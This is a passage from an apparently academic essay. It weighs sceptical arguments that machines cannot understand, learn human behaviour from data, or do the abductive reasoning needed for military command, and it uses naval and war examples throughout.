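| Arm, brake on for the first tick only | A | A | B | C | A | B |

A digital computer has a vast but finite number of states. Suppose a robot looks at a red square for a minute, and its makers claim that its program gives it an experience of red. Engineers can record all its sensor input during that minute. With that input fixed, the program goes through a single sequence of states, which can be matched one by one to the states of a large enough counter. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary physical objects also pass through a sequence of states without repeating any, because their surroundings constantly affect them. A rock could therefore replace the counter. If going through the program's states produces the experience of red, then the rock has that experience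 too, along with every other experience for which someone can list the states of a program. This would mean that experience is everywhere, a view called panpsychism.

The main reply is that the rock doesn't run the program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that a program consists of rules about what would happen in every state, including states that never come up on a particular run. A physical system runs the program only if it follows all of those rules. For example, a satellite navigation program can redirect a driver who misses an exit, but a written log of the turns it gave on one journey can't. Putnam's rock is like the log because it matches only one run of the program, and a slightly different breeze might have prevented even that match.

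Chalmers concedes part of Putnam's case. He agrees that a physical object can satisfy all the rules of a program that takes no input, as long as the object contains a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. He concludes that such programs have too little structure to explain a mind.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with two robots. Both look at a red square throughout. The first, R1, runs a full program that could respond to other colours. The second, R2, can only go through the sequence of states for red. Bishop turns R1 into R2 by deleting, one at a time, the branches of the program that the robot never uses while it looks at red. If R1 has a bright experience of red and R2 has none, the experience must fade or vanish at some point. But each step only removes instructions the robot was not using. Bishop finds it implausible that removing them could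 affect what the robot feels, and concludes that R1 and R2 must have the same experience.

Chalmers objected that R2 only "acts like a clockwork toy", since it no longer responds to its surroundings. Bishop replied by imagining that the link between R1's camera and its image memory fails, so that the memory always shows a red square. R1 would also stop responding to its surroundings, but its program would process the same data as before, and Bishop thinks its experience would be unchanged.

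The broken camera example does not establish Bishop's conclusion. R1 has lost its connection with the outside world, but it still has the full program, including the branches that Chalmers thinks are essential. If someone put a picture of a blue square in its memory, it would report blue. Bishop's deletion of branches is a stronger objection to Chalmers, because it is hard to see how instructions that a computer never carries out could make a difference to a feeling. But a program stripped of its unused branches is like a log of one journey, and it is also hard to accept that such a log is a navigation program. Someone who gives this second point more weight can consistently reject Bishop's argument.

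Neither side has shown that the robot will misreport a colour. R1 correctly reports a red square at every stage, and so does R2 while the square stays red. Bishop wants to prove that the robot lacks experience, but this would make no difference to its reports. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth asks whether AI systems might become conscious "as well as intelligent", and says that no definitive answer is possible while researchers disagree about what is sufficient for consciousness. A navy can find out whether its software can tell red buoys from green ones without answering that question.

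### From a lack of understanding to gross errors

Bishop ends his paper by predicting that chatbots will improve but will "ever remain prey to egregious behavior" because they lack genuine understanding. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. The prediction, which Carchidi extends to military systems, does not follow from the Chinese room argument.

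Searle assumes that the man in his story gives answers as good as a native speaker's. If the room made foolish mistakes, a defender of strong AI could say that a better program would understand. Even someone who accepts Searle's whole argument therefore has no reason to expect wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes his narrow conclusion as that programming a computer may make it *appear* to understand language without producing real understanding.

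A lack of understanding is not enough to cause gross errors. Searle says that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", but it adds more reliably than a clerk. Bishop opens his paper with networks that play Go at a superhuman level, and on his view these understand nothing either. He therefore still needs the premise that, in some tasks, only a system that understands can avoid gross errors.

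Bishop accepts that a device does not always need "deep understanding" to do its job. He says understanding matters when people treat machines as agents or have "unconstrained, unfolding interactions" with them. A conversation is one example, and a submarine's encounter with an unfamiliar vessel might be another. But his own account of the Chinese room describes a system that understands nothing and handles conversation perfectly, since he says the man in the room has in effect passed an unconstrained Turing test. He can hold both views only if he thinks nobody could write the rule book in practice. That is a claim about what engineers can build, and thought experiments about perfect rule books cannot support it.

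The support Bishop offers is mostly examples. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, accepted a request to add a "liter of books" to a shopping list. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues made a toy turtle with a slightly altered surface, and a network classified it as a rifle from every angle they tested. Bishop says people still see a turtle because they understand what turtles are. He also quotes an unnamed source close to Waymo, the self-driving car company, saying in 2018 that the unusual situations its cars met were "endless".

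These cases show that systems built before 2021 made errors that people would not make, but not that the errors came from a lack of understanding or that later systems will repeat them. Bishop's own account of Tay suggests another explanation. Microsoft developed Tay from XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that had held more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015. XiaoIce's designers had cleaned its data and written some of its responses by hand to keep it from giving offence. On Bishop's view neither chatbot understood anything, so a lack of understanding cannot explain why XiaoIce lasted for years and Tay was offline within a day. The difference probably had more to do with their users and their safeguards, which engineers can change.

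Bishop points out that after early gains, XiaoIce's conversations had stayed at an average of about 23 turns for several years. He takes this as a sign that it lacks understanding, but he admits that many conversations between people are shorter. The length of a conversation also does not measure how often a system makes serious mistakes.

Earlier in the paper, he comes closest to explaining the errors when he argues that neural networks represent everything as points in a mathematical space and compare things by the distance between them. He doubts that this suits a messy world, and asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" would be. If he is right, such networks will do badly on problems that do not fit the method. But this objection applies to only one way of building AI, so it cannot support a claim about all computation. It also looks weaker than it did when he wrote, because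 language models turn words such as "banana" and "door" into long lists of numbers and use the words correctly.

Bishop would do better with the more modest premise that understanding gives people a reason to trust someone in an untested situation. If a trainee sonar operator understands why a whale sounds different from a submarine, her instructor can expect her to cope with a recording unlike those in the course. When a machine gets the same score without that understanding, the score is good evidence only about recordings like those in the test. The turtle fits this pattern, because the network's success in recognising the ordinary toy almost every time did not show how it would classify the altered one.

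On this version of the argument, a machine that lacks understanding won't necessarily fail, but it takes more testing to find out whether it will. A navy would have to test its sonar software against sounds that an enemy had designed to fool it, and repeat the tests whenever the enemy changed its methods. The navy could also test the premise that only understanding can prevent mistakes on sounds unlike any in the software's training data. It would have less and less reason to believe this if each new version of the software made fewer of those mistakes.

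## Whether human intelligence can be learned from data

Searle and Bishop deny that machines understand, but a machine without understanding might still behave just like a person. Other sceptics say that machines could not match human behaviour either. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples of it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings change in ways no mathematical model can capture, so past data cannot prepare a machine for what comes next. Either claim, if true, would threaten military plans for AI, because most current AI learns from data.

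### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person, and they give her better conditions than any real engineer has. Her examples of human behaviour contain no errors and no irrelevant detail. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she has a guarantee that a suitable program exists. They reason that if she cannot succeed, real engineers cannot either.

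Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The situation might be the positions and speeds of the ships around a patrol boat, written as a string of n ones and zeros, and the behaviour might be one of eight helm orders. Suppose that competent officers would give either of two of those orders. A program that chose at random would then match them a quarter of the time. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better:

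Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program A, given a random situation s, picks a behaviour from B_s, the set of things a person might do in that situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, so random guessing would succeed with probability |B_s| / |B|, here 2/8. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n². If n is 400 and the margin is 1/n, the program only has to match the officers 25.25% of the time to pass. Ingenia's method doesn't have to produce such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

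The program also has to fit into her computer's memory. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that it runs quickly once she has it, so the only difficulty is finding it. They call this task AI-by-Learning and claim that it is intractable.

Computer scientists usually consider a method fast enough to be practical if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding a solution takes far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, including many problems that programmers have failed for decades to solve quickly. As *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains, computer scientists came to accept NP-hardness as enough reason to call a problem intractable, although the conjecture that NP-hard problems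 have no fast methods remains unproved. The claim about AI-by-Learning therefore depends on that conjecture (strictly, on the version that covers methods using random samples). Most specialists believe it, so this is only a small weakness.

### How the proof works

Van Rooij and colleagues show by reduction that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

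Imagine a box that produces pairs, each made up of a string of n ones and zeros and one further digit, also a one or a zero. Someone promises that the box is one of two kinds:

- Perfect: a short, fast program exists that always predicts the last digit from the string.
- Chance: no short program predicts the last digit with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

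If n is 400 and c is one half, no short program can do more than about one part in a million better than a coin toss on a chance box. The problem is to tell whether a given box is a chance box or a perfect one. This is hard, even though a score of 100% is far from a score of 50%, because a perfect box might use a cipher to work out its last digit, and its output would then look random to anyone without the key. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a proof that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 to show that the problem is hard.

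Their own proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give the method pairs from the box, as though the strings were situations and the last digits were human behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so guessing scores 50%.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs from the box. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
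4. If the box is perfect, a good program exists, so the method will almost certainly find one that clearly beats 50%. If it is a chance box, no such program exists, and the best score stays close to 50%.
5. The best score therefore gives away which kind of box it is, and every step was fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy", which looks human only until someone tests it rigorously. Companies build their systems in months or years, so on this view they must have failed at the task, with errors that "cannot be contained to be small".

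Van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to single abilities as well as to the whole mind, because people can use perception, language and reasoning in an unlimited range of situations, whereas the rules of chess limit what can happen in a game. If they are right, the theorem would apply even if a ministry asked only for machine vision. They also say that engineers cannot build a mind piece by piece, because quick ways to make the pieces and join them would add up to a quick way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out. But this argument shows only that either making the pieces or joining them must be slow. If only the joining is slow, a navy that wants a single piece could still get it quickly.

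### Guerzhoy's objection

The main point of *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto, is that the box in the proof has nothing to do with people. AI-by-Learning is supposed to be the task of learning from human behaviour, but step 2 needs a method that can learn from whatever the box produces, including ciphers. The proof does not rule out a method that learns human behaviour well but fails on ciphers, and an AI company needs only a method of that kind.

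Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof does not depend on the data coming from people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognisers. The proof would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks were doing it by 2012. He also suggests the task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same reasoning would make this task intractable to learn, although a few lines of code can do it.

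If the data can follow any pattern, the theorem shows only that no method can quickly learn every rule that a computer can quickly apply. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. Proofs of NP-hardness concern the worst case, and a particular case can be much easier. For example, it is NP-hard in general to tell whether a list of either-or conditions can all be true together, but a computer can do it quickly if each condition mentions only two things.

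Training neural networks is another example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with only two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Deciding whether any set of weights makes this network fit a given list of examples is as hard as any problem in NP. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights every day. They can do so because they accept an approximate fit and their data are far from the worst case.

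Van Rooij and colleagues do place one restriction on the data: a computer must be able to generate samples quickly. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant when defending the theorem. Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little. The output of a cipher satisfies it, and so does a stream of ungrammatical sentences that nobody would write. Human behaviour has much more structure. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and a learning method can exploit that.

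A defender of the theorem could argue that human behaviour includes ciphers. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, and a signals clerk with a secret key produces text that no outsider can predict. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become easy if the data include the clerk's working, and that the failure to learn is obvious and uninteresting if they leave out the key. The second case would not matter to a navy that wanted a machine to do the clerk's job, because it would give the machine the key.

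He also rejects the claim that, because Ingenia works under such good conditions, the theorem shows that real engineers face a task at least as hard as hers. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her clean data, but they may have made it much harder by requiring a method that works on any data.

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that existing AI systems do not meet even the theorem's standard, which is to beat guessing by a small margin. But a language model that guessed each next word from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be right once in 50,000 times and produce gibberish, which existing models do not. The theorem describes what happens as situations become more and more complex, so success at one level of complexity does not refute it. For the same reason, a planner cannot use the theorem to conclude that any particular task is too complex. Van Rooij and colleagues say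 that situations of real-world complexity would take astronomical resources, but the proof does not establish the level of complexity at which this happens.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is possible. He says that nobody has proved learning from human behaviour to be tractable either, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that AGI is not inevitable. Much depends on inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, which are used for images, look for the same small features in every part of a picture, so what they learn about a wheel in one corner helps in the others. This bias suits photographs well, but engineers may or may not find one that suits human behaviour as a whole.

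Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, a child is a computing system that learns to behave like other people within about twenty years, and with far less text than a language model needs. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to give children a brain that is ready to learn what people do. The engineers' main problem may be finding another starting point that works as well. That could be very hard, but the Ingenia theorem does not measure how hard.

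### Averages that come apart

Landgrebe and Smith set out their case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), and restated it in their October 2026 paper. They distinguish systems that explicit equations can describe from what they call complex systems, such as people and societies. A complex system in their sense takes in energy and never settles down. It behaves differently in different contexts, and the list of quantities needed to describe it changes as it evolves.

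The mathematical core of their argument is the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over time, along one long history, equals its average over all possible histories:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t, and E[X] is its average over all possible histories. Rolling a fair die is an ergodic process. One person who rolls it all year will average about 3.5, and so will thousands of people who each roll it once. An ergodic system also has no separate regions in which a history can get stuck. If a navy assigned each new boat for life to either an Arctic or a tropical port, the water temperature around a boat would not be ergodic, because no boat's lifetime average would match the fleet's average, however long the boat served.

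Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the idea with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin multiplies the player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over the two outcomes is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But over a long series of rounds, one player will have about as many wins as losses. A win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which works out per round at

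√0.9 ≈ 0.949

or a decline of about 5%. Someone who starts with £100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, but three of the four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players hold almost all the money.

The example shows how misleading an average can be for someone who has only one life to live or one war to fight, but it does not show that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. Two multipliers and a coin describe the gamble completely, and a computer could learn all three from a short record of play. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that real complex systems, unlike the gamble, lack regularity, by which they mean recurring patterns. Their argument must therefore depend mainly on this lack of regularity, and they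 have to show separately that human behaviour has so few recurring patterns.

### From changing worlds to failed learning

A training program can measure errors only on examples it has. Landgrebe and Smith write this measured error, the empirical risk, as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where n is now the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to an example, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. What matters to the user is the true risk, which is the average penalty over everything the system will meet in use. Suppose a navy's sonar software misidentifies 200 of 10,000 test recordings. Its measured error is 2%. If the sounds at sea come from the same distribution as the test recordings, meaning the same kinds of sound in the same proportions, statistics gives good reason to expect an error of about 2% at sea too.

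That reason disappears if the distribution changes. An enemy may put quieter submarines into service, and the software may then miss most of them despite its excellent score. Engineers call this difference between training data and actual use a distribution shift. Landgrebe and Smith argue that it always occurs where human intelligence is involved, because people and their environment are non-ergodic, so nobody can take an adequate sample of them. They made the same argument in an earlier paper about conversation, where speakers keep creating new contexts and changing what they intend.

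They are right that a good test score guarantees nothing once the distribution has shifted, but they confuse distribution shift with non-ergodicity, and either can occur without the other. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its multipliers never change, so a program that has learned them will be as accurate about the hundredth round as about the first. A harbour whose weather follows the same cycle every year may be ergodic, but a camera system trained only on summer pictures can still fail there in January.

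A system can also work without a guarantee. How much a distribution shift reduces its performance depends on how much the new situations have in common with the old ones and whether the system has learned the features they share. Sonar software that relies on the noise of one type of propeller will miss a submarine with another type, while software that has learned more general signs of a submarine may still find it. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no learned feature of human life stays useful for long, but grammar, the laws of physics and most people's wish to stay alive are all fairly durable.

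### Can a computer simulate a brain?

People who believe that AGI is possible sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues, proved versions of it in 1989. For any continuous function f, meaning one whose output never jumps when its input changes slightly, and any margin of error ε, there is a neural network g with a single hidden layer such that

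|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

for every input x within fixed limits. The network may need an enormous number of neurons. If intelligent behaviour is a function that turns what people perceive into what they do, the argument goes, then some network can reproduce it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that the network exists. Training may never find it, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* makes the same point about Blum and Rivest's result. They add that the theorem covers only inputs within fixed limits, while the real world keeps producing new kinds of input. They also doubt that there is a stable function to copy. This last doubt is less convincing. A sailor who reacts differently to the same alarm tomorrow may do so because she remembers today, and engineers can include the past among a network's inputs. Still, Landgrebe and Smith are right that the theorem does not make AGI likely.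 It removes one possible obstacle, that neural networks might be too simple to represent intelligent behaviour.

A deeper argument for AGI comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could.

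The argument from his principle has three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws determine how it changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time t according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a quantum computer can therefore simulate the brain as precisely as anyone wants.

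Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that it does not supply the equations and starting state, which they think nobody can obtain. The brain also constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so an exact simulation would have to include those exchanges too. This is a convincing objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but no military plan depends on doing that.

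They also say that even a perfect simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history and could not predict an open environment. But brains cannot predict one either. Pilots don't know what the enemy will do next, so they watch and react. If engineers could connect a simulated pilot's brain to an aircraft's sensors and controls, it would watch and react as the pilot would. An air force wants a machine that flies well, and such a machine doesn't need to forecast the whole battle.

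### Must a machine model a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run mathematical models, so no computer can reproduce a system's behaviour without an adequate model of that system. Their argument assumes that doing what people do requires modelling how people work. An example in van Rooij and colleagues' paper suggests that it may not. There are many ways to sort a list. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order until no such pairs remain. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and puts each into its place among those already sorted. Brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people can carry out either method, and the result is the same even though the steps and materials differ.

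Van Rooij and colleagues use this to warn psychologists that a machine that behaves like a person may work quite differently inside. The warning is sound, and it also implies that engineers can sometimes reproduce the behaviour without copying the mechanism. Chess programs beat the best human players without modelling how those players think. For most military tasks, a machine doesn't have to behave like a person at all. An uncrewed minehunter can search in a pattern no sailor would choose, as long as it finds the mines.

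Landgrebe and Smith think that human abilities depend on the whole system that produces them, and they point out that diseases and drugs that disturb only part of the brain can severely impair thinking. This shows that a human brain needs its parts, but it leaves open whether something else could do the same work. Similarly, a damaged heart valve can kill a patient, but surgeons can replace it with a mechanical one that has no living tissue.

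Landgrebe and Smith's position is stronger for more open-ended tasks. Engineers can build a minehunter without modelling a sailor because they can define and measure success. Nobody can define in advance a good decision for every crisis a warship might face, so engineers tend to rely on examples of what people have done. The machine's performance then depends much more on how well those examples cover the situations it will face.

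### Do people escape the argument?

People also learn from limited data. A naval officer has lived through one history, and the next war may be unlike anything in it. If learning from past experience left a learner unable to cope with a non-ergodic world, the officer would be unable to cope as well.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. But they also accept that the brain is a physical system, so by their own account non-ergodicity does not prevent every physical system from responding suitably. Their case must therefore rest on their other claim, that nobody can build or train a machine with whatever lets the brain do this. Since they offer no theorem for that claim, it depends on the evidence about what machines can do.

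The description of people is also too generous. Officers train for years, with brains that evolution had already prepared for a world of objects, threats and other people, yet surprise attacks still often succeed against them. Guerzhoy cites the philosopher David Hume on a related point. Logic does not guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and whether learning from experience works depends on the universe we live in. Anyone who says that it works for brains but not for machines needs evidence of a difference between them.

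Much of human skill is practical and works below the level of consciousness, and Landgrebe and Smith say in the new edition of their book that no training data for it could ever exist. Nobody can write down everything a helmsman does to hold a small boat steady in a rough sea, but a robot could collect its own data by moving the rudder and measuring what happens, which is roughly how the helmsman learned. It is unknown whether that would be enough for all practical skills.

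Landgrebe and Smith also predict that AI systems will fail if testers keep challenging them with fresh material from changing situations. The systems, they argue, cannot cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, that claim is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences, so many sentences that users type into a chatbot have never appeared before, and chatbots often answer them sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith must mean situations that are new in some deeper way. A fair test of their prediction would give the same new situations to people and machines and count how often each fails.

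## Whether command in war needs abilities that machines cannot have

Landgrebe and Smith think machines will fail in open-ended situations of every kind. Other sceptics limit their claim to command. They think machines lack the kind of reasoning commanders need to judge situations that nobody has met before.

An early version of the argument came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American armed forces. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate an AI programme led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In his scathing evaluation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

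### What Dreyfus said computers could not do

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, as Dreyfus reported, a ten-year-old beginner beat the chess program that Simon had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw. Dreyfus found similar disappointments in problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He blamed them on three things that people do and digital computers cannot:

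- People take account of things at the edge of their attention, which Dreyfus called fringe consciousness. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts to work through possible moves, as a program does from the beginning.
- People see which features of a problem are essential. A program would need a plan to tell it this, then another program to make the plan, and so on without end.
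- People tolerate ambiguity. A chess program needs a definition of "danger", but whether one piece is in danger depends on the whole position, including the dangers to other pieces. A player makes the idea only as precise as the next move requires.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and judged what digital computers could do in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
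|---|---|---|---|
| Association, where meaning is irrelevant | Word-by-word dictionary | Programmable | Computers do it |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Programmable | Computers do it |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the best human players |
| Non-formal activities, where meaning depends on context | Translation, recognising distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Programs do much of it, with some errors |

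Simon's forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus made a worse mistake than Simon by thinking that AI was already close to its limits, though he conceded that a computer could in principle work through every possible game of chess. He was also wrong about non-formal activities, since ordinary digital computers now translate between languages and recognise faces in poor light.

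Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his time. Engineers made little progress on vision and translation by writing out rules, and much more once they used networks that learn from examples, which is how Dreyfus said people learn such skills. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought these tasks might need a new type of computer whose individual components did not carry out simple, easily described functions. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run as programs on digital computers. Dreyfus also allowed for machines "of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype, so he never claimed that all machines were incapable of intelligence.

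The part of his argument that still has force concerns relevance. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results. But the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish examining every fact that might matter, and if it ignored most of them, it would sometimes miss the decisive one. Nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance. A commander has the same difficulty, and also faces an enemy who is trying to hide the decisive fact.

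But most human bettors don't hear about the quarrel either, and Dreyfus admitted that a machine considering only a horse's age, jockey and past results might do better than the average handicapper.

### Reasoning to the best explanation

The Duke of Wellington said that the whole business of war was to work out what you don't know from what you do, which he called "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". Philosophers call this kind of guess abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it roughly as follows:

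1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be no surprise.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Abduction differs from deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and from induction, which generalises from observed cases. Induction and abduction could have led to different conclusions during the Gallipoli campaign. In November 1915 Australian and New Zealand troops stopped firing for about three days, then shot at the Ottoman patrols sent to investigate. The Ottomans learned that quiet trenches still held soldiers. In December the Allies withdrew secretly at night, leaving behind rifles rigged to fire by themselves. An Ottoman officer who reasoned by induction would have expected the trenches to be full. To discover that the Allies had left, he had to think of an explanation that recent experience made seem unlikely.

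A computer can easily compare explanations once it has a list of them. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

P(explanation | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation)

The probability of an explanation, given the evidence, is proportional to how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, multiplied by how likely the explanation seemed beforehand. Suppose an Ottoman staff had noticed long silences and unusual traffic on the beaches at night, and had put these invented numbers on three explanations:

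| What the Allies are doing | Probability beforehand | Probability of the evidence if true | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 32% |
| Preparing an attack | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.0058 | 27% |
| Leaving | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 41% |

The evidence makes evacuation the most likely explanation, although it began at 1%. But the hard part of abduction is thinking of the right explanation. If nobody had listed evacuation, the same calculation would have put the probability of resting at 55% and of an attack at 45%, and more evidence of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

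The computer scientist Erik Larson argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that no known method gives computers this ability. In his view, older rule-based AI performs deduction, machine learning performs induction, and no combination of the two amounts to abduction. Programs for medical diagnosis have ranked explanations for decades, but people supplied the list of possible diseases. Larson's claim is about what researchers know how to build, so a new method could make it false.

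### The case against an AI general

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Journal of Strategic Studies, 2023), Hunter and Bowen applied Larson's argument to war. They concluded that AI will be of limited use in command, and that more data or computing power will not change this. They rely on two sets of premises, and a reader can accept either set without the other.

Their premises about war draw heavily on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Unlike chess, war is not bounded by rules. Commanders act on poor information against an enemy who responds to their actions. Their decisions therefore require abduction, in small engagements as well as grand strategy.

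Their premises are that machine learning works by induction and that induction can't do the job of abduction. So they are unimpressed by victories in games, or by a 2020 contest in which a program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. They cite the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who observed that a simpler threat fooled the program after it had become used to complicated ones.

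The premises about war are plausible for a general judging where an invasion will come, but they do not hold for every decision in a battle. An air-defence officer who must choose which of twenty incoming missiles to shoot at first has a well-defined problem that resembles many earlier trials.

A deeper weakness in the premises about machines is that "induction" describes how training sets a network's weights, but the trained network need not work by induction. A network trained on many sums with their answers may end up with a method of adding that also works on new sums. Similarly, training on millions of written explanations might produce a system that can suggest explanations for new events, though whether it does has to be tested. Even if such a system only recombines what it has read, an officer who thinks of evacuation also does so partly because he has heard of armies evacuating.

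Hunter and Bowen also appeal to undecidability, which Turing proved for the question of whether a program will stop. They cite a proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues that players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can set up positions whose outcome no general procedure can always determine. They reason that if a card game is undecidable, war must be worse. But people have no such general procedure either, and they still play *Magic* well. A commander needs to make a better decision than the enemy, which doesn't require a method that solves every possible war.

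Larson, Hunter and Bowen are most convincing when they describe existing methods. A ministry that wants an automated general should ask its supplier how the system finds explanations that nobody has given it. But the lack of a good answer today doesn't show that there will be none in 2040. Dreyfus made a very similar inference about digital computers.

### Carchidi on the creative use of language

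When Carchidi wrote that machines will probably never replicate some aspects of human behaviour, he had a different ability in mind. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, set out the case for language. He builds on René Descartes, who in 1637 proposed conversation as a way to tell people from machines, and on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who found three features in ordinary speech:

- It is unbounded. People combine a finite stock of words into an unlimited number of new sentences.
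- It is appropriate. What people say fits the circumstances, and others can follow it.
- It is free of stimulus control. Circumstances prompt what people say without causing it.

A soldier who hears shelling may say that it sounds like the enemy's guns, or that his brother would hate it here, or say nothing at all. An observer can make sense of each response afterwards but could not have predicted it from the noise. Carchidi says speech must be unbounded, uncaused and appropriate all at once. Random words would be unbounded and uncaused but not appropriate, while a parrot trained to greet visitors would speak appropriately but only when prompted by their arrival.

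Carchidi argues that language models don't replicate this. They only continue the text they are given, so their output is tied to their input in a way that human speech is not. He also thinks science cannot explain the full human ability, because it is neither determined nor random. In the paper, he mainly argues against the claim that language models serve as theories of human language, and his argument against that claim is strong.

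It is harder to assess as a limit on what machines can do. Language models already produce new sentences that suit the occasion, which is much of what an observer can check. The remaining requirement, freedom from stimulus control, concerns what causes speech. If the brain is a physical system, something in it presumably causes a soldier's remark, even if nobody can trace the cause. People have also often made useful things before they could explain them. For example, bakers raised bread with yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive.

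Part of Carchidi's point does matter to a headquarters, because a good staff officer raises things nobody has asked about. If a machine answers only the questions it is given, commanders will get polished answers but no warning when they have asked the wrong question.

### Language models in war games

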